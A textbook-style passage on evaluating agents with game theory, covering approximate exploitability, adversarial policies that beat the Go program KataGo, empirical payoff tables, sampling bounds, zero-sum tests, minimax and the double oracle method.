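A game like chess or Go has too many policies to list, so Ay cannot be computed directly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for large games. They instead train an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. The agent under test stays fixed, so the best response can be learned in a stationary environment. In small games their estimate converged to the true exploitability, and in large ones the method learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent trained by playing against itself.

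A trained opponent can earn at most as much as a true best response, so the gain it finds is a lower bound on the true deviation gain, apart from sampling error. A large gain therefore proves that an agent is exploitable. A small gain may only mean that the training was too short or explored too little. For example, an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors that has only learned to play Rock and Scissors earns at most −0.1 against (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which makes the mixture look safe even though Paper would earn 0.3.

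This weakness also affects methods that use a learned response as a training target. The methods in *ApproxED* adjust the players' policies to minimize an approximation of exploitability. If the learned responses miss a good deviation, the policies can score well on this approximation while remaining vulnerable to that deviation.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known demonstration is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, which under idealized conditions converges to an equilibrium. It had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

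They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could play only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's neural network on any position. Its own search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played weaker versions from earlier in KataGo's training, then stronger ones as its win rate rose. Later it played against KataGo searching more per move. Go researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

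Their first adversary trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer-Go scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on the repaired program, this time with 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

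| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped, but not enough to make the program safe.

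We can express the result as exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the two sides play each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of games then earns 0.946 on average. KataGo's exploitability at that search setting is therefore at least about 0.946, out of a maximum of 1, despite its superhuman strength in ordinary play.

The adversary plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. It is close to a best response to KataGo but a bad response to almost every other player. Other superhuman programs share the weakness to some extent. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance.

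### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network searched only 32 visits per move, so an evaluator who reused that adversary would have found nothing to exploit. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

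Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued and expanded. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer, to test whether earlier programs were vulnerable because they used convolutional networks.

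| Defended program | Search per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack unrelated to rings. The adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. This attack took 6% of the compute used to train the program it beat, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The other four adversaries in the table used variants of the ring attack. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one variant to the next.

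The nine-round defence provided some protection, and the final program beat all the earlier adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary outside the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the program's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled. The final adversary from the nine rounds had 26% of the program's compute and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Testing only the new adversary at high search would have made the program look almost secure.

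Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues infer that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and that ways to generate varied adversaries with less compute would help. They also suggest training against a population of opponents instead of a single current one.

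## Estimating a payoff table from play and checking its class

The games so far came with their payoffs. For trained agents, or for bidders in a complicated market, nobody can write the payoffs down in advance, but a simulator can play out any joint policy and record what each player earned. We can build an empirical game from such records in three steps:

1. Choose a finite set of policies for each player.
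2. Run the simulator many times for every combination of the chosen policies.
3. Enter each player's average payoff in the cell for that combination.

The policies in step 1 can come from any source. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, study agents that colour a graph together. They define several styles of play, train a neural network for each, and average the payoffs from simulated games for every combination of styles. Other analysts vary one parameter of a hand-written rule, save snapshots of an agent during training, or let an algorithm add policies during the analysis.

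*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) proves that the average in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the true expected payoff. Its accuracy depends on many independent runs. Two deterministic agents that always start from the same position play the same game every time, so a thousand runs between them give no more information than one. Random opening positions solve this, but the average then estimates the payoff of a slightly different game.

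### From 27 cells to ten rows

The three-bidder auction of Wellman and colleagues, with its policies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, is a small example of the procedure. The winner of each auction pays their own bid. The simulator draws new values for the goods before every run, which is the main source of noise.

Three bidders with three policies each have 3³ = 27 joint policies. Because the bidders are interchangeable, these reduce to ten situations, and 10,000 runs of each take 100,000 runs in place of 270,000. Wellman and colleagues store the results in a *heuristic payoff table*, which has one row for each way of dividing the players among the policies:

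| Policies in use | Payoff at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
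| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | – | – | 22.0 |

In general, n players with |S| policies each have |S|ⁿ joint policies, but a symmetric game needs only

C(n + |S| − 1, n)

rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see why, line up the players in order of their policies and put a divider between one policy and the next. The line has n players and |S| − 1 dividers, and each choice of places for the players gives one row. Five bidders with three policies need C(7, 5) = 21 rows instead of 243 cells. The saving is large but the number still grows fast. Ten players with ten policies need 92,378 rows, and at 1,000 one-second runs per row the simulations would take almost three years.

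We find the expected payoff against a mixture by weighting each row by the probability that the other players produce it. Suppose the other two bidders each bid 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. They both bid 0.3 with probability ¼, differ with probability ½, and both bid 0.5 with probability ¼. A bidder at 0.3 then expects 51.5/4 + 44.7/2 + 36.9/4 = 44.45, and a bidder at 0.5 expects 40.7.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses another formula, which draws all three players from the mixture and averages over the rows in which at least one of them uses the policy. In this example, it gives 42.3 for a bid of 0.3. The first calculation is correct for the payoff of one player among n. Any player using the policy could be the one whose payoff we want, so rows where several players use it should have more weight than this formula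 gives them.

### How many games each cell needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to fall from its true mean. If every result lies in an interval of width c, then after m games

P(|average − mean| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²/c²).

With payoffs between −1 and 1, c is 2 and the right-hand side becomes 2 exp(−me²/2). Let K be the number of payoffs we have to estimate. The probability that at least one of them is off by e or more is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, or 2K exp(−me²/2). If we want this to be no more than d, we need

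m ≥ (2/e²) ln(2K/d).

For ten agents in a symmetric zero-sum game, only the entries above the diagonal of the payoff table are free, so K = 45. With e = d = 0.05, the formula gives 800 × ln 1,800, or about 6,000 games per pair and 270,000 in all. On this scale, an error of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of win rate.

The number of games needed per pair depends mostly on e. Halving e to 0.025 raises it to about 24,000, while making d ten times smaller adds only 1,842. The number of agents also has little effect on the games per pair, but it increases the number of pairs. With 100 agents, each of the 4,950 pairs needs about 9,800 games, for a total of over 48 million.

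Published tables often fall far short of these numbers. Tuyls and colleagues examined matches between versions of the Go program AlphaGo. For one set of three versions, the pairs had played 63, 65 and 133 games. From this they could conclude, with probability at least 0.78, that all the win rates were accurate to 0.15. They also had a three-by-three table for Leduc poker, a small card game, with 100 games per cell and payoffs between −13 and 13. To get all 18 payoffs within 0.05 with 95% confidence, they calculate, would take 886,000 games per cell. Our formula, with c = 26, gives about 890,000. (The general formula printed in their paper lacks a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, though the figure of 886,000 includes it.)

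Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs. Bennett's inequality also uses the largest variance v of any cell, and Wellman and colleagues give the resulting requirement as

m ≥ 2 ln(2K/d) · (c/(3e) + v/e²).

Suppose our ten agents play a game in which every pair draws at least 80% of the time. With wins and losses scored 1 and −1, v is at most 0.2, and about 1,400 games per pair are enough. If evenly matched agents never draw, v is 1 and we need 6,200 games per pair, slightly more than Hoeffding's bound requires. In practice we have to estimate the variance from the same games, which reduces the advantage somewhat.

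### What an equilibrium of the estimated table is worth

Let u be the true payoffs and û the estimated ones, and suppose that they differ by at most e in every cell. The expected payoff of a mixed joint policy is a weighted average of cells, so its estimate is also off by at most e. Now let σ be a Nash equilibrium of the estimated table. For every player i and every policy s of that player in the table,

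uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) + e ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + e ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2e.

The middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium for û, and the other two steps each apply the error bound once. Therefore, no player can gain more than 2e by switching to another policy in the table, so σ is a 2e-Nash equilibrium of the true game restricted to these policies. In the example above, with 6,000 games per pair, 2e is 0.1.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two policies earn 0.5 and 0.6 but we estimate both at 0.55, then e is 0.05, and we may choose the first and lose 0.1, which is 2e.

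The argument also works in reverse, so every true equilibrium has deviation gains of at most 2e in the estimated table. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) combines the two directions. If we list every joint policy whose gains in the estimated table are at most 2e, the list contains all the true equilibria, and nothing on it has a true gain above 4e. Listing only the exact equilibria of the estimated table may miss true ones.

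These guarantees usually allow for much more error than actually occurs. Wellman and colleagues built a smaller auction with two bidders, two goods and two policies, for which they could calculate the true payoffs exactly. With 20 runs per cell, the bound based on variance allows an error of up to 5.63 in each payoff, and so a gain from deviating of up to 11.26. At the equilibrium of their estimated table, the true gain from deviating was 0.01.

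Bootstrapping gives a more realistic figure. For each cell, we draw 20 results with replacement from the 20 recorded, build a new table from them, and measure how much a player could gain by deviating from the original table's equilibrium. Across fifty such tables for the small auction, the average gain was 0.24 and the 95% level was 0.72. The method carries no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that its estimates can be far too optimistic when the payoffs are skewed or include rare extreme results.

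Neither the bound nor the bootstrap covers a policy outside the table, because the chain of inequalities needs an estimate for s. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a symmetric zero-sum game with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **Policy 2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
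| **Policy 3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose we have found only policies 1 and 3. In the table of these two, policy 3 beats policy 1, and the equilibrium is for both players to use policy 3. More games between them would only make us surer of this. But policy 2, which we have not found, earns 2 against policy 3. Even using only the policies we have, we could play more safely than the equilibrium by choosing policy 1 with probability 0.41 and policy 3 with probability 0.59, which would limit any opponent to 1.22.

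Researchers who cannot compute a true best response often pool the policies from several training methods and measure deviation gains within the pool. Wang, Ma and Wellman found that a joint policy can have a low deviation gain within the pool but a high one in the true game.

### Saving simulations

So far every cell has received the same number of games. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues instead sample in rounds. After each round they update the error bounds and stop simulating any payoff they have already estimated accurately enough. They found that this "progressive sampling with pruning" could reach the same error rates as uniform sampling with far less data.

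*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) gives a progressive sampling algorithm that stops sampling a payoff once it has enough samples, given their observed variance, to estimate that payoff to within e. The algorithm needs almost as few samples as a method that knew every variance in advance. If all the variances are equal, though, it can't stop sampling any payoff until near the end.

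The other rule is regret pruning, the subject of *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022). It drops a joint policy when some player clearly does better by switching, which makes that joint policy very unlikely to be even an approximate equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues compared the rules in an auction with six policies and found that regret pruning contributes more as e gets smaller, because a bad joint policy becomes obvious after the same number of games whatever accuracy we want elsewhere. The rule as described suits a search for pure equilibria. In every cell of Rock-Paper-Scissors, some player does better by switching, so the rule would drop all nine cells even though the mixed equilibrium uses them.

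We can also learn more from each run. In a simulated supply-chain competition, one run took seven hours of processor time, and the payoffs depended heavily on random customer demand. Wellman and colleagues report that correcting each payoff for the level of demand, a method called control variates, cut the number of runs needed by up to half.

Konicki and colleagues need fewer runs because they keep part of the order of play. In one of their games, player 1 chooses one of ten actions, chance then produces event A or B, and player 2 sees only the event before choosing one of ten actions. A plan for player 2 has an action for each event, so there are 100 plans and 1,000 joint policies. But the game has only 200 endings, and player 1's action determines the probability of A. If we estimate the payoffs of the endings and these ten probabilities, one run improves the estimate for every plan that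 can lead to the same ending. For the same number of runs, their payoff estimates were much more accurate than those in an ordinary table.

#### Leaving cells empty

A table may also stay incomplete. Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, ask how many cells an algorithm must inspect if each inspection shows the exact payoffs. For an exact equilibrium of a k-by-k game the answer is all k², even if the game is zero-sum. An approximate one can be much cheaper. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this method inspects only 2k − 1 cells:

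1. Pick any row and inspect all its cells, to find the column player's best response to it.
2. Inspect the rest of that column, to find the row player's best response to the column.
3. Let the column player use that column, and let the row player choose between the original row and the new one with equal probability.

Half the time, each player's action is a best response to the other's, and the rest of the time switching would gain at most 1, so neither player can gain more than 0.5 on average by deviating. For k = 100 this takes 199 cells out of 10,000, but a gain of half the payoff range is a poor approximation. Fearnley and colleagues also prove that for the error to shrink like 1/log k, the number of cells must grow at least like k log k.

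Real games often require simulating less of the payoff table than the worst case does. Wellman and colleagues describe a search that records the largest deviation gain found so far for each joint policy. It repeatedly picks the joint policy for which this gain is smallest and simulates another of its neighbours. The search usually confirms that a pure joint policy has low deviation gains after visiting a small part of the table.

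#### Predicting payoffs

We can also fill the empty cells with predictions. In the three-bidder auction, we could estimate what a bidder at 0.4 earns against two at 0.3 by averaging the payoffs at 0.3 and 0.5, which gives (51.5 + 44.2)/2 = 47.85. The prediction correctly implies that switching from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the bidder's payoff. But it is 2.6 below the simulated value, and a difference of only 0.1 determines whether all three bidding 0.5 is an equilibrium. Neural networks and other regression methods can fit the payoffs more flexibly, and analysts can check the predicted equilibria by simulating them.

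If a game has many players, we can approximate it with a smaller one. Suppose 25 traders each choose one of three policies, so the payoff table has 351 rows. *Deviation-preserving reduction* replaces this game with a four-player game. Each player controls one trader and treats each of the other three players as a block of eight traders with the same policy. Only 30 of the 351 rows then need simulating. The reduction preserves symmetric pure equilibria, because a player who switches policy still changes the policy of only one trader, as in the full game. For mixed equilibria, it can be arbitrarily wrong in the worst case. Wellman and colleagues cite a study of financial markets with up to 216 agents, reduced to four or six players, in which the error was small relative to the noise in the markets.

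### Testing for zero-sum and symmetric payoffs

The class of a game determines which methods can solve it, so we need to check that the estimated table belongs to the class we expect. The table may not be zero-sum or symmetric even when the underlying game is.

If both players' payoffs are estimated from the same matches, noise cannot make a zero-sum game look like it isn't one, because the payoffs sum to zero in every match and therefore in the averages. If A + B is not zero, the cause is the scoring or the game itself, so running more matches will not fix it.

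Checking symmetry requires a tolerance, because A[i, j] and A[j, i] are usually estimated from different matches. In a symmetric zero-sum game their true sum is 0, but if each estimate is within e of its true value, the estimated sum can fall between −2e and 2e. With e = 0.05, a sum of 0.08 is compatible with symmetry, but 0.2 is evidence against it.

If a table records only wins, draws make the two agents' win rates add up to less than 1. Suppose agent 1 wins 40% of its matches against agent 2, loses 30% and draws the rest. The win rates add up to 0.7, and subtracting ½ from each, as Hernandez and colleagues do, gives −0.1 and −0.2, as if both agents were losing. Counting a draw as half a win gives 0.55 and 0.45, which become 0.05 and −0.05 after the subtraction. Football's scoring system has a similar effect, because a win distributes three points in total and a draw only two. Two teams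 that agreed to take turns winning would each average 1.5 points per match, instead of the 1 point they would get by always drawing.

**Seat advantage** arises when one player moves first or holds some other privilege. Suppose agent 1 averages 0.5 against agent 2 when agent 1 moves first, and agent 2 averages −0.1 against agent 1 when agent 2 moves first. These should add up to 0 in a symmetric game, but they add up to 0.4. To repair the table, we let every pair play in both seats and average A with −Aᵀ:

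(A − Aᵀ)/2.

Agent 1's entry becomes (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and agent 2's becomes −0.3. If the true table is antisymmetric and the estimates differ from it only by noise, this averaging never increases the largest error, and usually reduces it by pooling two sets of matches.

We should check the part this repair removes, (A + Aᵀ)/2, before discarding it. If it is about 0.2 everywhere, moving first adds about 0.2 to every agent's payoff, and removing it changes no best responses. If it varies from pair to pair, some agents benefit more than others from moving first. The repaired table then describes a game in which a coin flip decides who moves first and each player must use the same agent whether it moves first or second. If players could choose an agent separately for each position, ten agents would give each player 100 options.

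**Shaped rewards** are extra payments for intermediate steps, which developers add to help agents learn. The Leduc poker table of Tuyls and colleagues shows what they can do. Poker is zero-sum in chips, but these agents learned from scratch and paid penalties for illegal moves:

| Row, column | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | −2.26 | 0.02 | −2.24 |
| A, E | −2.06 | −1.72 | −3.78 |
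| A, F | −1.65 | −1.43 | −3.08 |
| B, D | −4.77 | −0.13 | −4.90 |
| B, E | −4.02 | −3.54 | −7.56 |
| B, F | −5.96 | −2.30 | −8.26 |
| C, D | −2.71 | −1.77 | −4.48 |
| C, E | −2.52 | −2.94 | −5.46 |
| C, F | −6.10 | 1.06 | −5.04 |

Every sum is negative, whereas in a zero-sum game every sum would be 0. The joint policy (A, D) is an equilibrium. Someone who assumed the game was zero-sum would still find this equilibrium if they stored only the row player's payoffs, but would find no pure equilibrium if they stored only the column player's payoffs and reversed the signs to get the row player's. Rescoring the matches by the chips that changed hands fixes the problem.

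If a small violation remains after such repairs, the 2e argument bounds its effect on equilibria. Let h be the largest absolute value in A + B. We can replace A by (A − B)/2 and B by (B − A)/2, which keeps the zero-sum part of the game and drops the common part. No payoff changes by more than h/2, so an equilibrium of the new table is an h-Nash equilibrium of the old one. For the poker table, h is 8.26, which is too large for this guarantee to be useful.

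### Which payoff changes leave best responses alone

A game can also fail the test B = −A and still have the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Multiplying all of the row player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change their best responses. Neither does adding an amount that depends only on the column, like the bonuses added to the Prisoner's Dilemma earlier. If the amount for column j is cⱼ and the column player uses the mixture y, the expected payoff of every row rises by Σⱼ yⱼcⱼ, so the order of the rows stays the same. The same holds for the column player, except that the added amount may depend only on the row.

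The equilibria also stay the same, because the best responses determine them. Adding such amounts leaves the deviation gains unchanged too, but rescaling a player's payoffs rescales that player's gain.

We can treat a constant-sum game as zero-sum because subtracting the same amount from one player's payoffs in every cell doesn't change any best response.

*Strictly competitive* games seem to be a broader class. In such a game, whenever the players move from one joint policy to another, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. The definition says nothing about amounts, so it might seem to allow many games that are not zero-sum in any units. Game theorists had long asserted that it doesn't, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), could find no proof in the literature and supplied two. They show that the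 column player's payoffs must satisfy

B[i, j] = μ − λA[i, j]

for some positive number λ and some number μ, the same in every cell. Changing one player's units and zero point therefore turns any strictly competitive game into a zero-sum game.

Their first proof rescales A and −B so that the entries of each run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the rescaled matrices have their 0s and 1s in the same cells. Suppose they differ elsewhere, and take the cell where the difference is largest. By mixing between a cell with 0 and a cell with 1, the players can give the row player exactly the payoff of that cell. Strict competition then requires the column player's payoff to match that cell's as well, so the difference at the mixed joint policy must equal the largest difference. But the difference at the mixed policy is a weighted average of the cells' differences, with positive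 weight on a cell where the difference is 0, so it must be smaller than the largest. The matrices must therefore be identical.

The proof suggests testing a game by rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The game is strictly competitive exactly when the two rescaled payoffs add up to 1 in every cell. For example, if the row player's payoffs are 10 and 30 in the first row and 50 and 20 in the second, they become 0 and 0.5, then 1 and 0.25. If the column player's are 7 and 5, then 3 and 6, they become 1 and 0.5, then 0 and 0.75, so the game passes. *General Matching Games* (2025), which uses the same transformation, notes that the amount of computation grows only with the number of cells. The rescaling depends on the largest and smallest entries, which are especially prone to error in an estimated table, so it is safer to fit a straight line to all the pairs of payoffs and check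 whether noise can explain the deviations from it.

The condition must hold for mixed policies as well as pure ones. In this game the players rank the four cells in opposite orders:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −9 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 2, −4 |

But if the row player chooses Top and the column player tosses a coin, their expected payoffs are 1.5 and −4.5. Both would prefer Bottom and Right, which gives 2 and −4, so the game is not strictly competitive. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, point out that players who rank the pure outcomes in opposite orders need not rank mixtures that way. They also extend the theorem beyond finite tables to games whose policies form a convex set and whose payoffs are linear in each player's policy.

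Payoffs can also change by amounts that depend on the opponent's policy. Suppose a sponsor pays the row player in Rock-Paper-Scissors 2 whenever the column player chooses Rock. The best responses and the equilibrium stay the same, but the game is no longer strictly competitive because both players prefer Rock against Rock, worth 2 and 0, to Rock against Scissors, worth 1 and −1. It belongs to the larger class of *strategically zero-sum* games, in which the players face the same decision problem as in some zero-sum game. This class contains all strictly competitive games (*Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, 2019). With suitable learning rates, several standard learning rules behave in these games exactly as they would in the corresponding zero-sum game (*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, 2022).

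Payoff guarantees do not carry over in the same way. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, uniform play earns the row player 0 on average against any opponent. In the sponsored version, the same play earns ⅔ on average at the equilibrium but 0 against an opponent who never plays Rock.

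## Solving a two-player zero-sum game, small or large

In a two-player zero-sum game, the column player loses whatever the row player earns. A cautious row player can judge a mixture x by its worst case, min(Aᵀx), the lowest average payoff any column could leave them with. A cautious column player can judge a mixture y by max(Ay), the highest average payoff any row could earn against it. The first number is the payoff x guarantees the row player on average, and the second is the cap y puts on that player's average payoff.

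### The minimax theorem

No guarantee can exceed a cap, because min(Aᵀx) ≤ xᵀAy ≤ max(Ay) for every x and y. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 states that the best guarantee equals the best cap:

maxₓ min(Aᵀx) = min_y max(Ay) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. Nash's later existence theorem gives a short proof, since it guarantees an equilibrium (x, y). The row player can't gain by switching, so max(Ay) = xᵀAy. The column player can't either, so min(Aᵀx) = xᵀAy. The guarantee of x therefore equals the cap of y, and since no guarantee exceeds any cap, both are the best possible.

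The theorem does not hold in general without mixed policies. In Matching Pennies, a row player who always shows the same side can guarantee only −1, and a column player who always shows the same side can limit the row player only to 1. If both toss fair coins, the row player guarantees an expected payoff of 0, and the column player limits it to 0.

The row player can find a mixture of policies that guarantees v without predicting anything about the column player. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the mixture, provided the opponent can't see which policy the row player has drawn. Every equilibrium has the same payoff, so neither player has a reason to prefer one over another.

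Equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria. Then x guarantees the row player at least v, and y′ limits the row player to at most v, so xᵀAy′ = v. No row gives the row player more than v against y′, and no column gives the row player less than v against x. Neither player can gain by switching, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can solve the game separately, choose different equilibria, and still be in equilibrium when they play each other. This fails in the coordination game, where (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, but taking the first player's strategy from one and the second player's from the other can give (A, B), where both players get a payoff of zero.

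### Linear programming

To compute x, we treat the guarantee as one more variable and require every column to respect it:

maximize v
subject to Σᵢ xᵢA[i, j] ≥ v for every column j,
Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i.

This is a linear programme, because the objective and all the constraints are linear. The column player's problem has the same form with the directions reversed:

minimize w
subject to Σⱼ A[i, j]yⱼ ≤ w for every row i,
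Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and yⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j.

The second programme is the dual of the first. Averaging the first set of constraints with weights yⱼ and the second with weights xᵢ gives v ≤ xᵀAy ≤ w for any feasible solutions. The two optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming, and this equality is the minimax theorem. Algorithms can solve both programmes in time polynomial in the size of the table.

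A proposed solution is easy to check, because x and y are optimal exactly when their duality gap, max(Ay) − min(Aᵀx), is zero.

We can solve a small table by hand. Take A = [[3, −1], [−2, 1]]:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

With pure policies, the row player can guarantee only −1, by choosing Top, and the column player can cap the row player only at 1, by choosing Right. These differ, so there is no pure equilibrium. Let the row player choose Top with probability p. The row player's expected payoff is

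- 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against Left,
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right.

The first line rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they cross. Setting 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives p = 3/7, and both payoffs are then 1/7. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top earns 4q − 1 and Bottom earns 1 − 3q. These are equal at q = 2/7, where both are again 1/7. The row player therefore plays Top with probability 3/7, the column player plays Left with probability 2/7, and the value of the game is 1/7.

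We checked for a pure equilibrium first because the crossing point can be meaningless when one exists. For example, if Top paid 3 and 1 and Bottom paid 2 and −2, the lines would cross at p = 2, which is not a probability. Top would then be better than Bottom against both columns, and the equilibrium would be Top and Right, with value 1. The linear programme works whether or not there is a pure equilibrium.

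### An equilibrium policy does not exploit weak play

If the column player in this game always chooses Left, the row player's equilibrium mixture still earns only 1/7, because it earns 1/7 against either column. Always choosing Top would earn 3.

An equilibrium policy gets more than the value only if the opponent uses a policy that is not a best response to it. If we add a third column where the row player's payoff is 1 in both rows, the solution stays the same, because the column player has no reason to use it. An opponent who chooses it by mistake raises the row player's payoff from 1/7 to 1. The row player gains from this mistake without having to notice it, but gains nothing if the opponent chooses Left too often.

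Exploiting an opponent puts the guarantee at risk. If the row player raises the probability of Top from 3/7 to 4/7, the payoff against Left rises from 1/7 to 6/7, but the payoff against Right falls to −1/7. An equilibrium policy is therefore a good choice against a strong or unknown opponent, but it may not win by the largest margin in a tournament with many weak opponents.

### Double oracle: solving a game without listing it

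The linear programme needs the whole table, which nobody can write down for poker or StarCraft. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced a way round this in 2003, called the double oracle method. An oracle here is any routine that returns a best response in the full game. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player one policy.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small table formed by the players' current policies.
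3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture among all policies in the full game.
4. If neither best response earns more than its player already gets, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the table and return to step 2.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with both players starting from Rock alone, it takes three rounds:

| Round | Policies in the table | Equilibrium of the table | Best response in the full game | NashConv |
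|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper, which earns 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors, which earns 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | ⅓ each | None earns more than 0 | 0 |

The method had to build the full table here, because the only equilibrium uses all three actions. But suppose the game also had 97 forfeit actions, each losing to Rock, Paper and Scissors. A forfeit is never a best response to a mixture of those three, so the method would still stop after three rounds, with a table of 9 cells instead of 10,000.

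If the game is finite, the method always ends at an equilibrium. Suppose both best responses in some round are already in the table. The current mixtures are an equilibrium of that table, so neither response earns more than its player already gets. These are best responses in the full game, so no other policy earns more either, and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Every round before the last must therefore add at least one new policy. If the players have m and k policies, this can happen at most m + k − 2 times.

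### When double oracle must list nearly everything

The limit of m + k − 2 is of little use in a large game, where m and k may be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that practitioners often reach strong play after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to enumerate. They also construct games in which double oracle takes exponentially many rounds.

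In one game, the first player writes a string of k zeros and ones, and the second player wins only by guessing the whole string. Any equilibrium needs an enormous number of strings, more than a million when k = 20, because the guesser could exploit a player who favoured a few. An approximate solution takes much less computation. After 2t rounds the players have a 1/t-Nash equilibrium, so about 200 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01.

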